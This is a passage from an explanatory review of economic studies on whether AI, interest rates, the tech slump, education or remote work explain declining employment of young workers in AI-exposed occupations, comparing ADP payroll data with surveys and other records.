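The boom occurred partly because workers in exposed occupations kept their jobs while others lost theirs. Hiring fell less in exposed occupations during the pandemic, probably because office work could continue from home. When restaurants laid off dishwashers, employment of accountants rose relative to employment of dishwashers, even if nobody hired an accountant.

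The later decline reached the old baseline in late 2022 and continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates levelled off and then fell. The authors argue that it should have stopped at the baseline if it were only the end of that boom. They think the continued decline points to lasting changes that affect young workers, such as AI, disrupted schooling or remote work, more than to a temporary shock.

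That is good evidence against the idea that the labour market simply returned to normal, but weaker evidence that something new began with ChatGPT. On average, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. The exposed group lost 13 points in the nearly two and a half years before November 2022, or about 5.5 points a year, and 17 points over the next three and a half years, or a little under five a year. AI may have become the cause just as the pandemic effect ended, but a single longer decline would produce similar figures. The baseline also covers only two years, which is too short to show whether young people in these occupations were already falling behind before 2018.

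### Unemployment claims and first jobs

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for an early start. Three of its five authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute provided some of the funding.

The researchers used state unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. These give each claimant's last occupation, but only as one of 22 broad groups. They compared the number of claimants with the number of people employed in each group to estimate what they call unemployment risk, roughly the probability that a worker from that group is claiming benefits in a given month. They took exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and averaged them within each group. Construction scored lowest, at 0.07, and computer and mathematical work highest,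 at 0.74.

Frank and colleagues estimated that workers in fully exposed occupations normally have a risk 20% to 80% lower than workers in occupations with no exposure. That advantage grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk started rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterward.

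GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code, became generally available in June 2022 and might have raised unemployment risk for programmers before ChatGPT's release. But the risk also rose early in office administration, finance, and architecture and engineering, where a coding assistant is a less likely cause. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers increased after ChatGPT's release, and the authors accept that timing can't rule out AI as a cause there.

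By their account, the rise brought unemployment risk back to about its pre-pandemic level. This resembles the first half of the decline in the ADP records, when exposed workers lost their pandemic gains. The claims data show no equivalent of the second half, when young workers fell below the pre-pandemic baseline, but they are poorly suited to detecting such a drop. They cover workers of all ages and, like California's claims tracker, miss graduates who have never had a job.

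Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 makes up 10% of all job starts in a month but 9% of starts in the most exposed jobs, its job gap is −10.

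The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path. They took more than their share of AI-exposed jobs in the first four months after graduation, but this lead faded by about the sixth month. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in those first months and again about a year after graduating. Both were already behind earlier classes before ChatGPT came out, and their position changed little afterwards. They did not fall behind in the least exposed jobs.

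But the graduates were also short of well-paid jobs, and that shortage was somewhat clearer than the one in AI-exposed jobs. This suggests a weak market for graduates in general. The job records end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI made matters worse in 2025 and 2026, when the ADP gap was still growing.

The researchers' evidence on pay and coursework is harder to interpret. Before ChatGPT, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI earned more than other graduates. About 70% of that advantage disappeared afterwards, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for them. However, graduates whose university courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do found work slightly faster, relative to their peers, after ChatGPT than before. Both results are weak evidence because the salaries are estimates from a machine-learning model and the course descriptions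 date from 2017 or earlier.

Frank and colleagues conclude that too much else was happening in 2022 for ChatGPT's release to serve as a natural experiment, in which a single event separates a world without AI from one with it. They add that no single date separates the two, because the models had been improving for years and employers can respond to what they expect AI to do. They do not claim to have found the real cause of the gap.

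### Job postings and the speed of adoption

Job postings also began falling before ChatGPT's release. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) examined more than 238 million US postings from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford study. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI products. Postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

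They also argue that young workers' employment fell too soon for AI to have caused it. In the first version of the Stanford paper, nearly half of the decline among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT's model into their software in March of that year, and released a business version with stronger privacy guarantees in August. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large companies planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

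Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly conceded the point in February 2026. When they controlled for firm-time effects, the decline among the most exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024. They wrote that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other factors. A 2024 start better fits the pace at which companies adopted AI, but it means that AI can't account for much of the gap that had opened by then. The 2024 date also rests on the 2025 version of the within-firm regression, whose estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank by more than half in the August 2026 revision.

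*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a different exposure score to study job postings, giving more weight to tasks that people already use AI to automate. It reports that postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT. The gap stopped growing after 2023.

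This can be consistent with the ADP records, where the employment gap was still widening in 2026, because a single lasting drop in hiring can keep reducing employment for years. Suppose a company hires 100 people aged 22 every year, and all of them stay until they turn 26. It has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring 80 a year instead, that group shrinks by 20 a year for four years, then stays at 320.

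The same arithmetic weakens the argument that the end of a temporary boom should have shown up as a halt in late 2022. If hiring for exposed jobs fell in 2022 and 2023 and then stayed low, employment of young workers in those jobs could keep falling until about 2027, though most of the fall should come sooner because many people leave before they turn 26. If the gap keeps growing after 2027, a further drop in hiring would have to explain it.

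Job postings also don't fit well with the idea that AI affects juniors first. The New York Fed economists found no clear divergence between junior and senior postings within exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilized sooner.

They argue that an equal cut in hiring at all levels would still produce the age pattern in the ADP data. In their example, an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. A quarter of the 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them, so the group shrinks by 25%. The older groups stay level because younger colleagues age into them.

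This can explain why young workers' employment fell while older workers' did not, even if no employer preferred AI to a beginner, but not why hiring fell most in exposed occupations. Job postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to advertise more jobs they have less intention of filling.

### Interest rates

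Iscenko and Curto Millet think rising interest rates caused the drop in hiring. Higher rates make companies less willing to spend money now for a return later. Suppose a software company can spend $100,000 on a project that will bring in $110,000 in two years. At an interest rate of 1%, that future income is worth about $108,000 today, so the project is profitable. At 6%, it is worth about $98,000, so the company would do better not to hire anyone for it.

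They argue that exposed workers are concentrated in industries that depend heavily on the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Postings for exposed jobs also fell more steeply than postings for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

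Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues responded to the interest-rate objection with a measure of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, taken from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner. By that measure, occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. When the economists split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both.

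In the August 2026 version they added the measure to their regression across occupations. These are the gaps between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Panel of firms | No control | Controlling for rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Present since 2018 | −17.9 (3.6) | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Present since 2021 | −19.3 (3.3) | −17.4 (3.8) |

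Rate sensitivity, as measured here, explains little of the gap. Controlling for it barely changes the gap in the authors' preferred panel (the coefficient is −0.178 with the control and −0.179 without) and shrinks it by about a tenth in the other panel.

The weak part of this test is the measure, which comes from changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on the production of goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. It also combines workers of all ages, although a rate increase may affect a 23-year-old applicant differently from a 45-year-old employee. If software companies had come to depend on low interest rates during the pandemic, data from earlier decades would not show it.

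Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 study to support their own view, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when rates rise. That finding need not conflict with the Stanford result, because the jobs that economists considered easy to automate before generative AI included a lot of routine factory work, which scores low on exposure to language models.

Frank and colleagues tested the interest rate explanation for those years. In their unemployment data, the advantage of exposed occupations shrank as the Federal Reserve's policy rate rose. In a model without interest rates, AI exposure had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the policy rate, adding terms for the period after ChatGPT explained less than 0.1% more of the variation in unemployment risk, and those terms were no longer significant.

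Their test covers the actual rate increases of 2022 and 2023, but the whole country has only one policy rate, so almost anything else that changed on the same schedule would fit the data too. The Stanford test has the opposite weakness, because its 2020 measure isolates the effect of interest rates better but covers a different period.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper using government payroll-based records, falls between the two positions. It estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment up to mid-2025, but finds no evidence that monetary policy explains the rapid fall in hiring where AI exposure is highest. That fall came immediately after ChatGPT's release, which again seems fast for a technology that few companies had adopted. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators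 June 2026 Update* (2026) also cautions that, after adjustment, some of Tucker's trends may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

### The technology slump and the tax on research

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and fell sharply over the next two years, so part of the decline in jobs exposed to AI could be a correction in a single industry.

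A tax change took effect at the same time. Until the end of 2021, US companies could deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code made them spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Under the old rules, a start-up that had $1 million in revenue and spent it all on developers would have had no taxable profit. Under the new ones, it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, because the law counted that year as half a year. It would owe federal tax of 21% on the other $900,000, or $189,000.

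Frank and colleagues mention the tax change only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the employment gap has widened since.

The Stanford study does not directly test the tax change, but it argues that leaving out technology jobs addresses both explanations. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap. Excluding technology firms shrinks it by about a seventh, so the slump may explain part of the gap, but not nearly all of it.

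The published estimates exclude computer jobs and technology firms separately. The sample without computer jobs therefore still includes a marketing assistant at a software company, and the sample without technology firms still includes a developer at a bank. Neither exclusion removes other businesses that hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Manufacturers that employ research engineers also faced the higher tax bills. Still, technology is a small part of the labour market, even for graduates. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that high-tech industries employ 5.6% of all workers and 9.9% of those with degrees.

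### Few hires and few departures

In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens attribute young people's difficulties to an economy-wide "low hire, low fire" labour market. Newcomers suffer most because they need a vacancy, and fewer open up when companies stop expanding and employees stop changing jobs.

National figures fit this description. Between April 2023, when the labour market was at its tightest, and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points and their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. Among people aged 25 to 64, the share with a job rose slightly and their unemployment rate rose by only 0.6 points.

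In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens estimate how much of the change goes with each of five factors. They conclude that the fall in total job openings matters most. Rising demand for AI skills comes second, accounting for about 45% of the fall in the employed share of 18- to 24-year-olds and a third of the rise in their unemployment. These are the results for recent college graduates, in percentage points:

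| | Share with a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| More openings that require AI skills | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Less manufacturing employment | +2.22 | −1.60 |
| Immigration and women's federal employment | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| **All five factors** | **−1.06** | **+2.18** |
| **Actual change** | **−3.23** | **+1.98** |

The five factors together predict only a third of the fall in graduates' employment. The change they predict in unemployment is close to the actual one, but partly because a decline in manufacturing appears to have helped graduates find work, which is hard to believe.

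Job openings are also a poor way to separate the business cycle from AI. If a company stops advertising for junior analysts because software now does their work, the calculation counts this as weak demand for labour. The AI factor counts only advertisements that list AI skills, so it misses jobs that are no longer advertised. The St. Louis Fed estimates therefore can't show how much of the fall in openings AI caused.

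*Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also considers AI an unlikely cause. But it finds the business cycle an awkward explanation too, because "this is not a normal business cycle".

A general slowdown also began too late to explain the first losses in exposed jobs. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds was at a 54-year low of 5.5% in spring 2023 and reached 8.2% only in December 2025. Postings for exposed jobs had already been falling for about a year by spring 2023. Whatever reduced them in 2022 must have affected those jobs in particular. Higher interest rates or the technology slump might have done so.

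From 2023 onwards, the slowdown could have widened the gap if exposed occupations depend more than others on hiring people in their early twenties. In that case, young people's employment in those occupations should also rebound faster when companies start hiring again. Their employment there was still falling in June 2026.

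## Do education or remote work explain the gap?

Education may explain half or more of the gap. Remote work explains little of it in the ADP records, but in another large dataset it accounts for about 70% of what at first looked like an effect of AI. Both explanations are hard to test because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones that employ graduates and can be done from home.

In the quintile least exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no occupation in which more than 35% of workers have a college degree, and only two that people could do remotely. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers advertise remote work. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and janitors and electricians are near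 the bottom.

### Controlling for education

To control for education, a regression compares occupations with similar shares of graduates. Take 20 invented occupations of equal size, ten with low AI exposure and ten with high exposure. The table shows how the number of young workers changed in each kind:

| | Few graduates | Mostly graduates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | +10% (8 occupations) | −5% (2 occupations) | +7% |
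| High exposure | 0% (2 occupations) | −15% (8 occupations) | −12% |

The averages are 19 percentage points apart, but the gap within each column is only 10 points. The other nine points are there because graduate occupations did worse at both levels of exposure, and most of the highly exposed occupations are graduate ones.

The real data look similar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by the share of workers who had a degree in 2017 and added these groups to their regression across occupations. These are the gaps between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

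| Panel of firms | No control | Controlling for college share |
|---|---|---|
| Present since 2018 | −17.9 (3.6) | −9.1 (5.3) |
| Present since 2021 | −19.3 (3.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |

The gap halves in the first panel and is significant only at the 10% level. In the second, it shrinks by more than two-thirds and is not significant even at that level. The estimates also become much less precise, because few occupations have high exposure and few graduates, or low exposure and many graduates. The 95% confidence interval in the second panel runs from about −21 to +9 points, which includes both zero and the original 19-point gap.

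### A confounder or a channel

The nine points in the invented example have two possible explanations. If something unrelated to AI hurt graduate occupations, education is a confounder and the smaller gap is the better estimate. But AI may have hurt these occupations by replacing codified knowledge. Education would then be the channel through which AI acts, and controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

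Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range. The effect of AI could still be smaller than the lower estimate, because other differences between occupations may explain part of the remaining gap.

The pandemic is one possible confounder. Workers who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were roughly 16 to 19 when schools closed in spring 2020. In *The Canary in the Classroom*, a response to the first version of the Stanford study, Robbins argued that students who had learned largely online left college with fewer people who could vouch for them. Robbins also argued that before hiring a beginner, an employer wants a phone call from someone who has worked with them. Robbins drew on experience as a university dean and offered no data on whether such graduates find fewer jobs.

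The job market for recent graduates has weakened. According to the New York Fed (2026), unemployment among those aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. But the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who had a job fell both for those with degrees and for those without, and slightly more for those without. Unlike the unemployment rate, this measure doesn't improve when people give up looking for work. Leaving out students made little difference to the result.

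This is hard to reconcile with any explanation that applies only to graduates, whether or not it involves AI. But graduates who can't find office work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, which would reduce employment in that group too.

Looking at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately gives better evidence, though it is mixed. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs. A general problem in the graduate market would produce this pattern. If AI were affecting employment through what graduates learn, we would expect the most exposed graduate jobs to have done clearly worse than the others. But this test is weak, because none of these occupations is in the least exposed quintile and few are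 in the second, so their exposure varies less.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment grew overall but fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. A bad market for graduates can't easily explain that decline. The gap in these occupations also extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect people less in jobs that don't require a degree.

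Such jobs are too few to explain the overall weakness in employment among young people without degrees. The Economic Innovation Group calculated that customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds between 2018 and 2021, and data entry workers 0.2%. These jobs still help separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education, because many of the workers in them have no degree.

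### How remote work could hurt beginners

Beginners learn partly by working near experienced colleagues, which is harder when people work from home. If remote work slows training and makes supervision more expensive, companies with remote staff have a reason to hire people who already know the work.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that seems to have reasoned this way. While the pandemic kept its offices closed, the company hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except on teams whose members worked in different places.

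Emanuel and her co-authors also used national survey data to compare graduates in jobs that are easy to do from home, such as software engineering, with graduates in jobs that are not, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment in the jobs that are easy to do from home rose by almost one percentage point among graduates under 29 and fell slightly among older graduates. In the other jobs, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to older graduates' in 2020 but soon returned to its earlier level. The researchers calculate from this that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

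The two engineering jobs are a useful comparison because both are in the Stanford study's most AI-exposed quintile. The authors report that the difference between remote and on-site jobs remains when they hold AI exposure constant. They describe the 64% as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It stops in 2024, and the gap in the ADP records has widened since. Harrington told Michigan Public, in *Remote work – not AI – has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), that the story could change over the next few years. The analysis covers only graduates, so it can't explain the decline in AI-exposed jobs that few graduates hold.

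### The Broken Ladder

Lambert and Schindler directly tested remote work and AI as competing explanations. They used 407 million online job postings and records of 243 million new hires, which the data company Revelio Labs compiled mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

Lambert and Schindler's main outcome is the share of new hires who are junior. They count a job as junior if it falls in the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which are based on the job title and the worker's previous employment. They take their measure of AI exposure from *GPTs are GPTs*, as the Stanford study does. They measure remote work as the share of an occupation's job postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day of remote work.

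In condensed notation, their regression is:

share(i,t) = b₁ × remote(i) × post(t) + b₂ × AI(i) × post(t) + α(i) + δ(t) + error(i,t)

Here i is an occupation in one state, t is a month, and post(t) equals 1 from 2023 on and 0 before. The term α(i) removes lasting differences between occupations, and δ(t) removes changes that affect a whole state in a given month. The coefficient b₂ measures how much further the junior share fell in occupations with one standard deviation more AI exposure but the same suitability for remote work. A second version uses firms instead of states.

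The table shows the estimates in percentage points, first with only one of the two measures in the regression and then with both:

| | On its own | With the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure, by state | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI exposure, by firm | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The measures of remote work and AI each seem to explain the fall in junior hiring when used alone. When both are included, the remote work estimate shrinks by about 16% and the AI estimate by about 70%. In the job postings, where the outcome is the share that require no more than three years' experience, the AI estimate changes sign.

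Random errors in the AI scores could produce this result. The remote-work measure is based on what employers advertised, whereas the AI measure is based on GPT-4's judgement of what a language model could do. When a regression includes two correlated measures, it tends to attribute the effect to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating data in which only AI affected hiring, then adding random errors to the AI scores. Even when the errors varied as much as the true scores, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work less than 5% of the time.

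The simulation doesn't cover systematic errors, and one is likely because remote work and AI adoption seem to be linked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. The economist David Deming gives a possible reason in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from his newsletter Forked Lightning. He argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. If he is right, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work is an effect of AI at companies where remote work had made AI easier to adopt.

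Their check on firms' actual behaviour has the same problem. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, then compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. Junior hiring later fell by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. This is better evidence than an exposure score, but they had no equivalent data on which firms used AI.

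The University of Warwick announced the paper in stronger terms than the authors use, under the title *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. The authors write that their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI and concerns only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

### The same test in the ADP records

Lambert and Schindler shared their remote-work data with the Stanford team, who followed the state-level regression as closely as they could and got the opposite result. These are the ADP estimates for 2025, in percentage points relative to 2019:

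| | On its own | With the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Here the AI estimate grows when remote work is added to the regression, and remote work no longer predicts a fall in junior hiring. Neither remote-work estimate is significant at the 5% level.

Using 2019 as the base year makes the AI result look somewhat stronger. With both measures in the regression, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59, almost as far below the base year as the estimate for 2022 (−0.64). Measured from 2018, the fall by 2025 would be 0.93 points instead of 1.52.

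The two teams also define "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age in their replication, while Revelio's measure is based on job titles and work history. A 24-year-old hired as a senior analyst is junior by the first definition but probably not by the second, and the reverse is true of a 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job. If companies with remote staff avoid hiring inexperienced people of any age, Revelio's measure would detect it better.

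The sources also differ, since ADP's records cover everyone on the payroll of a fixed set of mostly larger American firms, while LinkedIn profiles cover people who choose to post their careers online. The mix of countries is a less likely cause of the disagreement, because Lambert and Schindler found the remote-work effect on new hires in each of their four countries separately. A replication that sorted ADP's workers by job title instead of age would show how much the definition matters. Until then, neither result is a good reason to dismiss the other.

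Remote work also explains little of the employment gap itself in the ADP records. The Stanford team controlled for it in two ways, again comparing the most and least exposed quintiles at ages 22 to 25:

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |

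The gap shrinks by at most 15% and remains statistically significant throughout. It also appears among jobs that people have to do on site. Those more exposed to AI include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Remote work can't have made it harder to train a teller who works at a counter. But computers were reducing the number of accounting clerks decades before ChatGPT, so a decline in clerical work isn't always due to generative AI.

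In the summary published with the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that neither education nor remote work alone would naturally predict job losses concentrated among young workers in occupations where AI is used to automate tasks. The age pattern is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because disrupted schooling and remote work would both hurt beginners most. The link to automation is harder to explain by education or remote work, but the regression that found it controlled for neither.

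### All the controls together

When the regression controls for interest-rate sensitivity, college share and remote work, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles falls to 8.0 points in the panel that starts in 2018 and 5.1 points in the one that starts in 2021. Neither estimate is statistically significant. College share accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since controlling for it alone lowers the gap to 9.1 and 5.9 points.

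These results don't rule out an effect of AI. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −19 to +3 points and from about −20 to +10, so both include zero and a gap as large as the original. The least exposed quintile is also a poor comparison group once the regression controls for education. It contains no graduate occupations, so the regression has to assume that AI exposure makes the same difference at every level of education. The separate results for graduate and non-graduate occupations suggest that the difference varies with education.

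The third quintile is easier to compare with, because it includes truck drivers as well as nurses and schoolteachers. Subtracting its published estimate from that of the most exposed quintile gives a very different picture:

| Controls | Gap to quintile 1, firms since 2018 | Gap to quintile 3, firms since 2018 | Gap to quintile 1, firms since 2021 | Gap to quintile 3, firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
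| None | −17.9 | −16.6 | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| College share | −9.1 | −14.0 | −5.9 | −15.5 |
| All three | −8.0 | −13.6 | −5.1 | −13.8 |

A gap of about 14 points relative to the third quintile remains in both panels even with every control. The Stanford team did not publish standard errors for this comparison, so its precision is unknown. It would also be wrong to attribute all 14 points to AI, because many graduates in the third quintile work in hospitals and schools, whose need for staff has little to do with AI, remote work or interest rates.

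## Do national surveys and government records show the same pattern?

They partly do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds was 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only two points in the best national survey for the comparison. Government hiring records are closer to ADP's and show a 12% fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed industries. Studies of unemployment find little sign of an effect from AI, but unemployment could stay almost level even if the ADP figures held for the whole country.

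### What each source covers

To check the Stanford result, researchers need up-to-date figures on age and occupation for a large number of workers. No US government source provides all of this:

| Source | Frequency | Age | Occupation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Yes | Yes | Few people in each group |
| American Community Survey | Yearly | Yes | Yes | Long delay |
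| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Quarterly | Yes | No | Industries only |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly | No | Yes | No separate figures for young workers |
| ADP sample | Monthly | Yes | Yes | Clients of one company |

The Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month. That is enough to estimate employment for the country as a whole, but not for young people in a single occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in each month's survey, and between 30 and 63 customer service representatives of that age. Estimated employment in such groups often rises or falls by 20% or more from one month to the next, which in a group of 30 is a change of only six people.

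The American Community Survey is much larger, but its results come out only once a year, after a long delay. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from payroll records, cover most employers in the country. They give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so an accountant and a cleaner at the same bank both count as bank employees.

### ADP and the American Community Survey

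For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP with the American Community Survey from 2022 to 2024, the latest year available to them. They used the same exposure quintiles for both and averaged ADP's monthly figures into yearly ones. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed one, in percentage points:

| Source | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
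|---|---|---|
| Survey, all young workers | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Survey, full-time employees only | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |
| ADP | −13.2 | not given |

(The 13.2 resembles the study's original headline figure only by coincidence, since the 13% came from a within-firm regression.)

The survey's gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its confidence interval extends only about six points below zero, so the gap is also clearly smaller than ADP's. Random variation in which households were surveyed therefore can't explain the difference. ADP's restriction to full-time employees can't explain it either, because applying the same restriction to the survey barely changes the result.

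In both the survey and the ADP data, employment growth among the youngest workers was weakest in the two most exposed quintiles. The ADP gap had grown to about 20 points by mid-2026, but the comparison with the survey ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the national gap grew as well.

### Where the two sources differ

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split the comparison into five broad sectors. The gaps are again in percentage points, and the survey figures are for full-time employees:

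| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Gap, ADP | Gap, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods production | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

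In white-collar services (professional, information and financial), the number of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by similar amounts in both sources, 8% in the survey and 6% in the ADP records. In ADP's other four sectors, that number rose by between 4% and 8% over the same two years to 2024, but more slowly than the number of young people in other jobs.

The ADP payroll data and the survey differ most in the education, health and public administration sector. There, young people's employment in the jobs least exposed to AI grew by 15% in the ADP data but fell by 12% in the survey. Their employment in the most exposed jobs grew in both.

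ADP's data overrepresents young workers in the sector with the widest gap, but this explains little of the difference. In a rough calculation from the table, ADP's five gaps average about 13 points when weighted by ADP's own sector shares and about 11 points when weighted by the national shares.

Over those two years, the survey and the ADP data disagree mainly about the comparison group, young people in the jobs least exposed to AI, such as cleaning and warehouse work. Their employment grew by between 11% and 17% in every ADP sector but was flat in the survey as a whole. The sources disagree much less about the most exposed jobs, which AI might be replacing. The survey shows a 2% fall in young people's employment in those jobs, and subtracting ADP's overall gap of 13 points from its growth figures implies a change of between −2% and +4%.

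The 19% headline figure measures how far young workers' employment in more exposed jobs fell short of keeping pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. If employment of young workers in less exposed jobs grew more slowly across the country than at ADP's clients, the national shortfall is smaller. One possible reason for the faster growth at ADP's clients is that the main sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, although it isn't obvious why this would favour the least exposed jobs.

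### The weighting problem

Some of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau turns survey answers into national totals. The bureau gives each respondent a weight, which is the number of people that respondent represents, and sets the weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It revised those estimates substantially for the 2024 survey, mainly because it had a better method for estimating international migration.

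A change in weights can look like a change in employment. Suppose 100 young warehouse workers answer the survey in both years, each with a weight of 100 in 2022 and 95 in 2024. The estimated number of young warehouse workers falls from 10,000 to 9,500, even if all 100 kept their jobs.

The revision most affected people who are not householders (their home is not in their name), including many young adults who live with their parents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile are not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed quintile. The average survey weight of young workers in less exposed jobs also fell by more between 2022 and 2024. This lowers the comparison group's estimated growth, which makes the gap look smaller.

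As a check, the researchers counted survey respondents without weighting them. This widened the gap for full-time employees from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which removes about a fifth of the difference from ADP. In education, health and public administration, employment in the least exposed jobs fell 12% with the weights but rose 5% without them. Employment in the most exposed jobs in that sector still grew 11 points more than in the least exposed ones, the opposite of the ADP pattern.

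Unweighted counts are not a reliable substitute, because they also change when some groups become more willing to answer than others. Still, they suggest that weighting explains less than half of the difference. The authors conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to the ADP sample, and they advise against applying it to the whole economy, particularly because jobs lost at firms in the sample may have reappeared at firms outside it.

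### Hiring records from the Census Bureau

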